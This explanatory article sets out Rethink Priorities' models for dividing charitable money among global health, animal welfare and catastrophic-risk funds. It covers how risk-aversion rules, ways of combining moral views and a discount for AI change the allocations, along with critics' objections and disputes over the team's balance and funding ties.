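For Rethink Priorities, Duffy applied several models to existing and hypothetical projects. One of them, weighted linear utility, comes from a 2023 paper by Bottomley and Williamson. It weights outcomes by their size instead of their rank. Larger benefits get less weight, while larger harms get more, up to twice the starting weight. The model then divides by the average weight. It too gives an existential risk project credit only for catastrophes that the project actually prevents.

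In the expected-difference-made model, a project gets credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe, whether or not one would have happened otherwise. The model calculates the project's expected value under each of many assumptions about how it changes the risk, then averages the results, giving extra weight to the lowest. Duffy uses the model to represent ambiguity aversion.

The table gives Duffy's scores as corrected in November 2023. The scores are powers of ten, so 3 means 1,000 units per $1,000 and −5 means −100,000. The units differ between models, so scores are best compared within a column.

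| Project | Expected value | Moderate difference-making aversion | Higher ambiguity aversion | Moderate avoid-the-worst aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, long-term, risky | 5.0 | −5.3 | −5.1 | 4.3 |
| Existential risk, long-term, conservative | 4.6 | −3.8 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Existential risk, near-term, risky | 3.2 | −3.3 | −3.1 | 2.3 |
| Existential risk, near-term, conservative | 2.8 | −1.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
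| Shrimp, ammonia (hypothetical) | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Shrimp, stunning | 1.6 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 1.4 |
| Bed nets | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The long-term projects affect the next 10,000 to 100,000 years, and the near-term projects affect the next 100 to 1,000 years. A "risky" project is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire, but it does more good if it works.

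The risky long-term project falls from first place to last under difference-making aversion. The conservative one loses little under ambiguity aversion because it probably lowers the risk somewhat. But it probably won't be what prevents a catastrophe, and both projects have negative scores in the difference-making column. A donor at the 3% level would already reject all four existential risk projects. Cage-free campaigns lose about half their value and bed nets about a fifth. Weighted linear utility gives similar results at a moderate level of risk aversion, but at the highest level Duffy tested, the small chance that cage-free campaigns do harm makes them worse than doing nothing.

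Risk aversion also changes how projects within the same cause compare. A campaign for road safety laws with a 24% chance of success has about the same expected value as bed nets, but even low to moderate difference-making risk aversion cuts the campaign's value relative to bed nets by at least half.

Avoid-the-worst aversion keeps the long-term projects on top but narrows their lead. The risky long-term project is about 80 times as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns by expected value, and about 16 times with this aversion (last column). Duffy attributes the narrower lead to the large amount of hen suffering that probably exists already. In the companion analysis of the next few generations, the same attitude made existential risk work look better relative to everything else, so its effect depends on how the bad states are modelled.

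That companion analysis also shows how much a project's chance of backfiring matters. Of Duffy's twelve project versions, all those with a 45% chance of raising the risk if they had any effect became worse than doing nothing under slight difference-making aversion. Versions with a 90% chance of helping remained better than doing nothing under small to moderate aversion.

These results don't show how risk-averse a donor should be. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' overview of the 2023 model asked how the team had chosen its "moderate" level of aversion and suggested using surveys. The question matters because the value of existential risk work turns negative at a level very close to no aversion.

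### The same reversal in the 2026 model

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives examples based on data from March 2026. In the first, a donor with $10 million counts only human welfare, gives effects more than 500 years away a tenth of full weight, and maximises expected value. All the money goes to Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity fund. The third example changes only the risk setting, to "upside skeptical", and all the money goes to GiveWell.

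| Fund | Expected value | Upside skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| Nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
| AI fund | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The upside-skeptical setting gives full weight to all simulated outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile. Above that, the weight falls exponentially, to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero by the 99.9th, and the model rescales the result by the average weight. GiveWell's simulated outcomes are close together, so its score hardly changes. The catastrophic risk funds get nearly all their value from outcomes above the 97.5th percentile, so their scores fall.

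The rule removes the largest benefits and leaves the largest harms at full weight, so a project can score below zero even if it most often does nothing. If the rule were applied to the individual runs of the invented extinction project, it would erase every success, because successes make up only 0.004% of runs, and keep every backfire. Rethink Priorities attributes the negative scores to the fact that, in the model, the most likely outcome is slightly harmful, but a score can be negative without that.

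The AI fund falls furthest, from 1.10 × 10^30 to −2.71 × 10^31. This drop implies that the discounted tail adds about 2.8 × 10^31 to the fund's original score, while its other outcomes subtract almost as much. For Sentinel Bio, the corresponding loss is only about 4% of the tail's value. The AI fund therefore seems to have a bigger upside and a far bigger downside, and these nearly cancel in the average. This is an inference from the totals, but it fits the 2023 model's assumption that AI work has a real chance of backfiring.

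Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that the 2.5% threshold is a judgement call and that a different one would have given different results. It now also separates distrust of extreme estimates from aversion to risk. This is useful because a donor may be willing to take risks and still think that a model's estimate of the benefits is too high. The model also separates the probability that an animal matters morally from how much it matters if it does. Risk aversion should count against helping chickens if there is only a 50% chance that they feel pain, but not if they certainly feel half as much as humans.

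Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* describes one of the simpler settings, "downside critical", which multiplies every harmful outcome by five. The invented extinction project has four successes for each backfire, so this setting would also make it worse than doing nothing.

### Contractualism's route to bed nets

Contractualism produces a similar ranking without a risk function. It is based on what people can justify to one another, so it compares individual claims instead of adding up all the welfare at stake. Rethink Priorities' *The CURVE Sequence* describes the resulting measure as "strength-adjusted moral claims addressed per dollar spent."

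The hypothetical extinction project lowers each living person's risk of death by about three in 100,000. Across eight billion people, that saves about 240,000 lives in expectation, but no single person has much of a complaint if the donor spends the money elsewhere. A child in a malarial area who lacks a bed net has a far stronger complaint. According to *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, Bob Fischer's report concludes that the surest global health work therefore ranks above other work, even work with a higher expected value.

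The argument works only if strong claims can outweigh very many weak ones. If the donor measured each claim's strength by its expected benefit alone and added the claims up, the result would be expected value again. The argument must also specify who can have a claim. It is doubtful whether people who may never exist can have one, and equally doubtful for animals on versions of the theory that base morality on relations between people.

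### Objections to difference-making aversion

Michael St Jules argues in *Better difference-making views* (2024) that difference-making aversion may lead a donor to do nothing, because almost any action has distant side effects. Suppose a donation has a 10% chance of causing a tornado and an equal chance of preventing one. The expected number of tornadoes stays the same, but with r(P) = P², this side effect scores −1 + 0.81 + 0.01 = −0.18, equivalent to 0.18 extra tornadoes. Doing nothing scores zero by definition, so it ranks higher unless the donation's intended benefit is large enough.

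A commenter on Clatterbuck's report suggested fixing the problem by comparing the best outcomes of one option with the best of the other, the middling with the middling, and so on, whatever circumstances produce them. The tornadoes would then cancel out. But this partly abandons the original idea of caring whether one's own action changed anything.

Hilary Greaves and colleagues (2022) object that someone who cares about the world should want good things to happen, whoever causes them. In a version of their example, the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 either way, while option B adds nothing on heads and 24 on tails. A therefore gives equal odds of a world worth 10 or 20, and B gives equal odds of one worth 10 or 24. B offers better prospects for the world, but the difference-making formula with P² scores A at 10 and B at 6.

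Clatterbuck replies that the attitude need not be self-centred. If a major philanthropist moved millions from child malnutrition to insects with a 1% chance of sentience, other people could reasonably protest that the money would almost certainly do nothing. A donor might care how many possible futures an action improves, as well as by how much. This reply addresses the charge of vanity, but B is still plainly better for the world in the example. Clatterbuck's choice between shrimp and people differs from that example because neither option is better at every level. Helping people gives a 90% chance of a world worth 50,000, which helping shrimp can never produce.

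Grilo's point about soil animals could undermine the most stable result in Duffy's table. Suppose the benefit to hens is 1 and the far larger effect on ants and termites is equally likely to be +10 or −10. The total is then either 11 or −9. The average is still 1, but the difference-making score with P² is −9 + 0.25 × 20, or −4. Cage-free campaigns look safe partly because Duffy counted only direct effects and assumed that animal and global health projects have little downside. Bed nets have side effects too. One commenter estimated that the meat eaten by the people saved lowers the value of GiveWell's top charities by about 9%, and thought that effects on wild animals might be larger. A donor who takes all such effects seriously and is averse to doing harm may find that no option is safe.

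### How Rethink Priorities' leaders said they would decide

Rethink Priorities' two chief executives at the time found no argument for any one of these theories decisive. They planned to keep calculating expected value, which they believed usually gives the same answer as a version that rounds very small probabilities down to zero. The two methods are most likely to differ on work to prevent extinction, since a donor who ignores any chance below one in 10,000 would give the invented project no value. The executives also planned to calculate risk-weighted expected utility and weighted linear utility, to see how risky their options were and to find work that does well under several theories, such as corporate campaigns for chickens.

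## Turning conflicting moral views into one allocation of money

Nobody has settled how much a hen counts morally or how much risk a donor should accept, but a donor with $10 million still has to decide where to give it. The donor could act on the most plausible set of answers, but someone with 51% credence in one moral view and 49% in its rival would then ignore the rival completely. Alternatively, the donor could assign a credence to each view and use a rule to combine them into a single split of the money. In Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization*, Davis argues that the several existing rules "profoundly disagree" about what to do, even when applied to the same beliefs and facts.

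Rethink Priorities first built tools for this in 2024, in a series called CRAFT. In the Portfolio Builder, users explore how the split of money between causes depends on attitudes to risk and on how quickly good uses for money run out in each cause. The Moral Parliament represents moral theories as delegates who must agree on a budget, and users choose both the theories and the procedure for reaching agreement. The team did not claim to know how to combine the two tools' results. The 2026 model handles both problems in one calculation.

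### How the 2026 model scores a fund

Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund and the Donor Compass, both built on the model, in May 2026. The Cross-Cause Fund pools donations and divides them using the organisation's own inputs, while the Donor Compass lets people enter theirs. The model allocates money among eight existing funds, because the team could not assess a wide range of individual projects and the funds already vet theirs. Two work on global health (GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund), three on animals (the EA Animal Welfare Fund and two run by the Navigation Fund), and three on catastrophic risks (Sentinel Bio and Longview Philanthropy's nuclear and AI funds).

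The team first estimates what each fund achieves in units that suit its work, such as years of human life saved or years of chicken suffering averted. These estimates contain a good deal of judgement. Duffy explained one of them, for cage-free campaigns, in the comments on Rethink Priorities' report of the fund's first distribution:

1. Animal Charity Evaluators, which reviews animal charities, had estimated that The Humane League helped between two and 44 hens per dollar in 2025. Duffy's distribution for this had a mean of 14.
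2. The Humane League's own figure was two hens per dollar. Duffy multiplied it by between six and 15, because the charity had not counted how much sooner its campaigns freed hens, then cut the result by 70%, because an extra dollar in 2026 probably achieves less than past dollars did on average. That gives about six hens.
3. Giving the two estimates equal weight produced about ten hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29.

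Vasco Grilo asked why Duffy had cut only one of the two estimates. Cutting both by 70% would have given about five hens. Grilo thought the first estimate should be cut by less than that, so his objection changes the figure by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the disputes over animals' moral weights.

Each worldview then turns the estimates into a score. At launch, a worldview consisted of moral weights, a weight for each of six time periods, an attitude to risk and an adjustment for AI. For each type of benefit,

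score = moral weight × Σ (value in period t × weight of period t)

and a fund's total is the sum over all its benefits. In Rethink Priorities' walkthrough of the model, GiveWell saves 11,706 life-years in the first five years, 910 in the next five, 325 in the following ten and 65 in the 80 after that. With weights of 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7, these come to about 12,900. Less disability and higher incomes bring GiveWell's total to about 20,000.

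Finally, the model allocates the budget in steps of $2 million. After each step, it lowers the score of any fund that just received money, because funds tend to pay for their best opportunities first. In the walkthrough, which uses $10 million steps, a donor with $100 million cares about the human far future and maximises expected value. The donor gives the first $10 million to Sentinel Bio and the second to the nuclear fund, and ends up giving $60 million to Sentinel Bio and $40 million to the nuclear fund. This donor has no moral uncertainty, so the split comes entirely from diminishing returns.

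### Two allocations from the same beliefs

Suppose a donor with $10 million has 20% credence in that longtermist view and 80% in an otherwise identical view that discounts the most optimistic simulations. The longtermist view ranks Sentinel Bio first, and the sceptical view ranks GiveWell first.

Under proportional voting, which Rethink Priorities calls credence-weighted aggregation, the model divides the money between the two views and allocates each share according to that view, so GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. Under maximising expected choiceworthiness, the model averages each fund's scores across the two views and gives all $10 million to the fund with the highest average, which is Sentinel Bio.

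Rethink Priorities explains that the longtermist view's scores are around 10^31, so even a fifth of that is far larger than the sceptical view's scores of around 10^4. This explanation is right for GiveWell, but the sceptical view gives the catastrophic risk funds enormous negative scores. The table shows the averages for the donor's actual credences and for a donor with only 4% credence in the longtermist view.

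| Fund | Average score, 20% longtermist | Average score, 4% longtermist |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.83 × 10^30 | −4.9 × 10^28 |
| Nuclear fund | 1.80 × 10^30 | −5.6 × 10^28 |
| AI fund | −2.15 × 10^31 | −2.60 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 19,842 | 19,805 |

If credence in the longtermist view falls below about 4.4%, the whole budget moves from Sentinel Bio to GiveWell. For the AI fund, the sceptical view's negative score is much larger in size than the longtermist view's positive score, so the donor would need more than 96% credence in the longtermist view before the fund's average rose above zero. Averaging therefore gives the most influence to whichever view scores a fund most extremely, whether that view is optimistic or pessimistic.

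Proportional voting avoids this because it doesn't use the size of the scores. It also ignores how strongly supporters of one view would object to grants chosen under another. By the sceptical view's numbers, the $2 million for Sentinel Bio does more than 10^24 times as much harm as the $8 million for GiveWell does good, so anyone who took those numbers literally would find the compromise appalling.

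Bargaining methods are meant to do better on both counts. Standard Nash bargaining calculates each view's gain, which is how much better an allocation is, according to that view, than the outcome without a deal. It then raises each gain to the power of the credence in that view and selects the allocation with the highest product. Multiplying all of one view's scores by a trillion multiplies every product by the same factor, so the selected allocation stays the same. That allocation also can't be worse than no deal according to any view. But someone must decide what happens without a deal, and that decision can change the result. The sceptical view could block nearly all funding for Sentinel Bio if the money would otherwise go unspent, but not if each view's share would be spent as that view recommends.

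According to its *Frequently asked questions*, Rethink Priorities prefers bargaining methods but does not rely on them alone. It gives each method a credence, advises giving none more than half, and averages the resulting allocations. If averaging the scores had 10% credence, for instance, a view that assigns astronomical values could determine at most a tenth of the budget through that method. This is a sensible safeguard, but it amounts to proportional voting among methods, which is itself a choice of rule.

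### The split at launch

For the launch, Rethink Priorities used 14 worldviews, including the five that ignore effects more than 100 years away, nine aggregation methods and an assumed budget of $200 million. Animal welfare received about 46% of the money, which left 54% for global health and catastrophic risks together. Within animal welfare, the EA Animal Welfare Fund received 13% of the total budget and the two Navigation funds received about a third. On the fund's homepage, *Cross-Cause Fund*, Rethink Priorities says it has less confidence in how it divides money among the catastrophic risk funds, because that depends on very uncertain guesses about how much extinction risk comes from each source.

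Rethink Priorities attributes the large share for animals to the number of animals, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. Worldviews that value the far future or hold that animals matter very little limit this share. Animal funds also run out of excellent opportunities sooner than global health funds.

Credences matter at least as much as any of this. In the walkthrough's last example, a worldview that values animals has 40% credence, and animal funds get 40% of the money under proportional voting. The real model is more complicated, but whoever sets the credences has a large influence on the split. Evidence about hens or bed nets can't determine what those credences should be.

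The fund has so far handled far less than $200 million. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first distribution was just over $700,000, about a third of one $2 million step. Rethink Priorities divided it according to the full recommended split because it treats each gift as part of a "megadonor". This makes sense if the rest of the $200 million is coming, or if other donors give in a similar pattern. Otherwise, the first dollars should go to each worldview's top choice before any go to funds that qualify only after several rounds of diminishing returns.

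It is hard to tell how far the split would move under other reasonable inputs. In May, Duffy told a commenter that a detailed sensitivity analysis would appear soon, but Rethink Priorities was still preparing it in November. The organisation does acknowledge that small changes in invertebrates' moral weights can substantially shift the share that goes to animals.

### The adjustment for AI

At launch, the model cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of every fund outside AI safety by 40%, including the biosecurity and nuclear funds. The announcement described this as the chance that a near-term AI catastrophe would reduce the value of other work. In the comments, Davis said the cut also covered less drastic changes that might leave a charity's work with little or no effect. He had informally asked several people who work on AI or cause prioritisation, some of them at AI labs, what discount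 seemed right, then used his own judgement to choose 40%. He called it "definitely an approximation" and hoped to replace it with a figure from a survey or a structured expert panel.

A commenter named Chris was sceptical about giving 46% to ordinary animal welfare projects when AI was progressing so fast. AI might change the world so much that the work of today's charities no longer matters. For example, a company's promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens would achieve little if AI transformed farming before the company carried it out.

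Davis thought 40% was large enough to allow for this. He added that a donation to an animal fund does not commit the fund to today's projects, and that AI might make some of its work more effective, for instance by greatly reducing the cost of monitoring farm conditions. Chris doubted that organisations adapt so easily. Davis also argued that the exact figure hardly matters. Raising the cut to 90% moved little more money to AI and reduced the total for catastrophic risks, probably because biosecurity and nuclear work lost value too. He said the allocation also depends on attitudes to risk, diminishing returns and the aggregation methods, and that a cautious worldview still gives little support to projects with a small chance of success when everything else becomes less cost-effective.

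The walkthrough's scores, which include no AI cut, help explain his claim. In the longtermist view, Sentinel Bio scores 1.12 × 10^31 and the AI fund 1.10 × 10^30. Cutting Sentinel Bio's score by 90% would leave it at 1.12 × 10^30, still slightly ahead. In the sceptical view, the AI fund's score is negative, so GiveWell would stay ahead even after a 90% cut. In any worldview where the AI fund is already ruled out, a uniform cut to the other funds doesn't change their order.

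The AI fund receives nothing in any of the walkthrough's examples because its estimated average benefit is smaller and its estimated possible harm is much larger. A donor who thinks AI safety deserves more has more reason to dispute those estimates than the 40%.

The result of the 90% test also doesn't address Chris's worry that AI would undermine some causes more than others. He suspected that people working on biosecurity could adapt more easily than people working on animals. A uniform cut can't represent that difference, whatever its size. Davis partly agreed. He wrote that some routes to an AI catastrophe involve biology, so measures such as making protective equipment more widely available might hold their value better than other work. He could imagine a later version giving biosecurity and nuclear work a different AI discount.

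The setting also confused at least one user of the Donor Compass. The quiz asked how much priority reducing AI risk should receive over other causes, on a slider from 0% to 100%. In a comment on Rethink Priorities' announcement, the user wrote that the question "baffled me". A hasty reader could take 0%, which meant no adjustment, to mean that AI risk doesn't matter. The user had no idea what 20% or 50% would mean, and found the advanced mode close to a raw spreadsheet, full of unexplained terms.

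### What had changed by November 2026

By November, Rethink Priorities had replaced the uniform cut with a separate multiplier for each fund. A value below 1 means AI will probably make the fund's work less effective, and a value above 1 means AI will probably make it more effective, perhaps by speeding up research. The model handles the chance of extinction separately. Users can now express Chris's view directly, although the multipliers are still guesses.

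The team also reduced the number of aggregation methods from nine to six and split the old time weights into two factors. The "wash-out" factor allows for effects that fade, or for a future smaller than the team assumed. The "cluelessness" factor allows for the possibility that any guess about whether distant effects are good or bad is arbitrary. In May, the launch model would have recorded the same number, such as a tenth of full weight for the far future, for a donor who expected the benefits to fade and a donor who could not tell benefit from harm.

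Another change separates years of life saved from years lived by people born later. A worldview that values only people who already exist can now exclude the years lived by people born later without being modeled as uncertain about the future. Duffy had said in May that the time weights did not distinguish those two positions well.

Moral theories that do not rank actions by their results still fit the model poorly. The model needs a single number for every option, and a duty to keep promises does not provide one. Rethink Priorities therefore describes its non-consequentialist worldviews as "proxies" for what such theories would recommend, and has not yet included virtue ethics. One commenter at launch objected that the default inputs gave consequentialism 60% credence, far more than the commenter did, and left out W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties. Adding Ross's theory would only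 partly help, since it would also have to be converted into scores.

### Who chose the inputs

Many readers welcomed the project, and several praised its openness. One reviewer quoted on the fund's homepage would have made some modelling choices differently, but could identify those choices only because the team had explained its assumptions so well.

Nick Laing also admired the work but worried about the balance of the team behind it. He asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank the researchers' interests, and concluded that half of them had been strong advocates for animal welfare and none had a special interest in global health. Two had been deeply involved in the project that produced the animal weights. He argued that a team's balance matters in a model with perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions, even if everyone does excellent work. He also thought Rethink Priorities should have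 disclosed more, including its past research on lead exposure and Davis's former role as a manager of the EA Animal Welfare Fund.

Davis replied that he considered no organisation in effective altruism unbiased on this question, including his own, and that this was why the team published its assumptions. He said the researchers Laing had listed were not the main contributors. Carmen van Schoubroeck, who led the project, had started in global health research, and Davis himself had founded a global health charity. Global health specialists had commented on the assumptions, and people from every cause had complained to him that the team favoured the others. He confirmed that two former employees now worked at the Lead Exposure Action Fund. He asked critics to identify specific inputs they thought were wrong.

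Laing had reason to look at the researchers he found on a Worldview Investigations page linked from the fund's website, since Rethink Priorities says that the project team comes mostly from its Worldview Investigations and Interdisciplinary Research teams. Still, researchers' past interests are weak evidence of bias in a particular number. Davis's request for specifics is fair, but outsiders would find it hard to meet without a sensitivity analysis showing which numbers matter. He argued that the effects of some inputs are too hard to trace for anyone to use them to favour a cause, but that also makes honest mistakes hard to spot.

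Rethink Priorities' financial ties are easier to check. It discloses past grants from Coefficient Giving, which runs the Lead Exposure Action Fund, and from Longview Philanthropy, the Navigation Fund and the EA Animal Welfare Fund. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving have also paid it for research. These ties cover every recipient except Sentinel Bio, or seven of the eight. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities General Support 2024* (2024) records one of these grants, $2.1 million from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, to support several programmes, including Worldview Investigations.

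Rethink Priorities says it plays no part in these organisations' grant decisions and estimates their cost-effectiveness independently. Because the ties extend across all three causes, they don't explain why animals get 46%. They are more relevant to which funds were considered, because the team chose funds it felt confident about and could get data on. Those criteria favour organisations it already knows.

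### Donors who have used the models

The money that has passed through the Cross-Cause Fund is the clearest evidence that either model has influenced donations. One donor quoted on the homepage gave that year's donations to the research behind the fund, and a commenter in Australia was considering switching to the fund even though it would mean losing a tax deduction. The launch announcement credits the CURVE research as part of the groundwork but names no funder that had used the 2023 model to divide its money. Donors who give the fund more than $500,000 don't have to adopt Rethink Priorities' views, because they can submit a preferred allocation generated with the Donor Compass.
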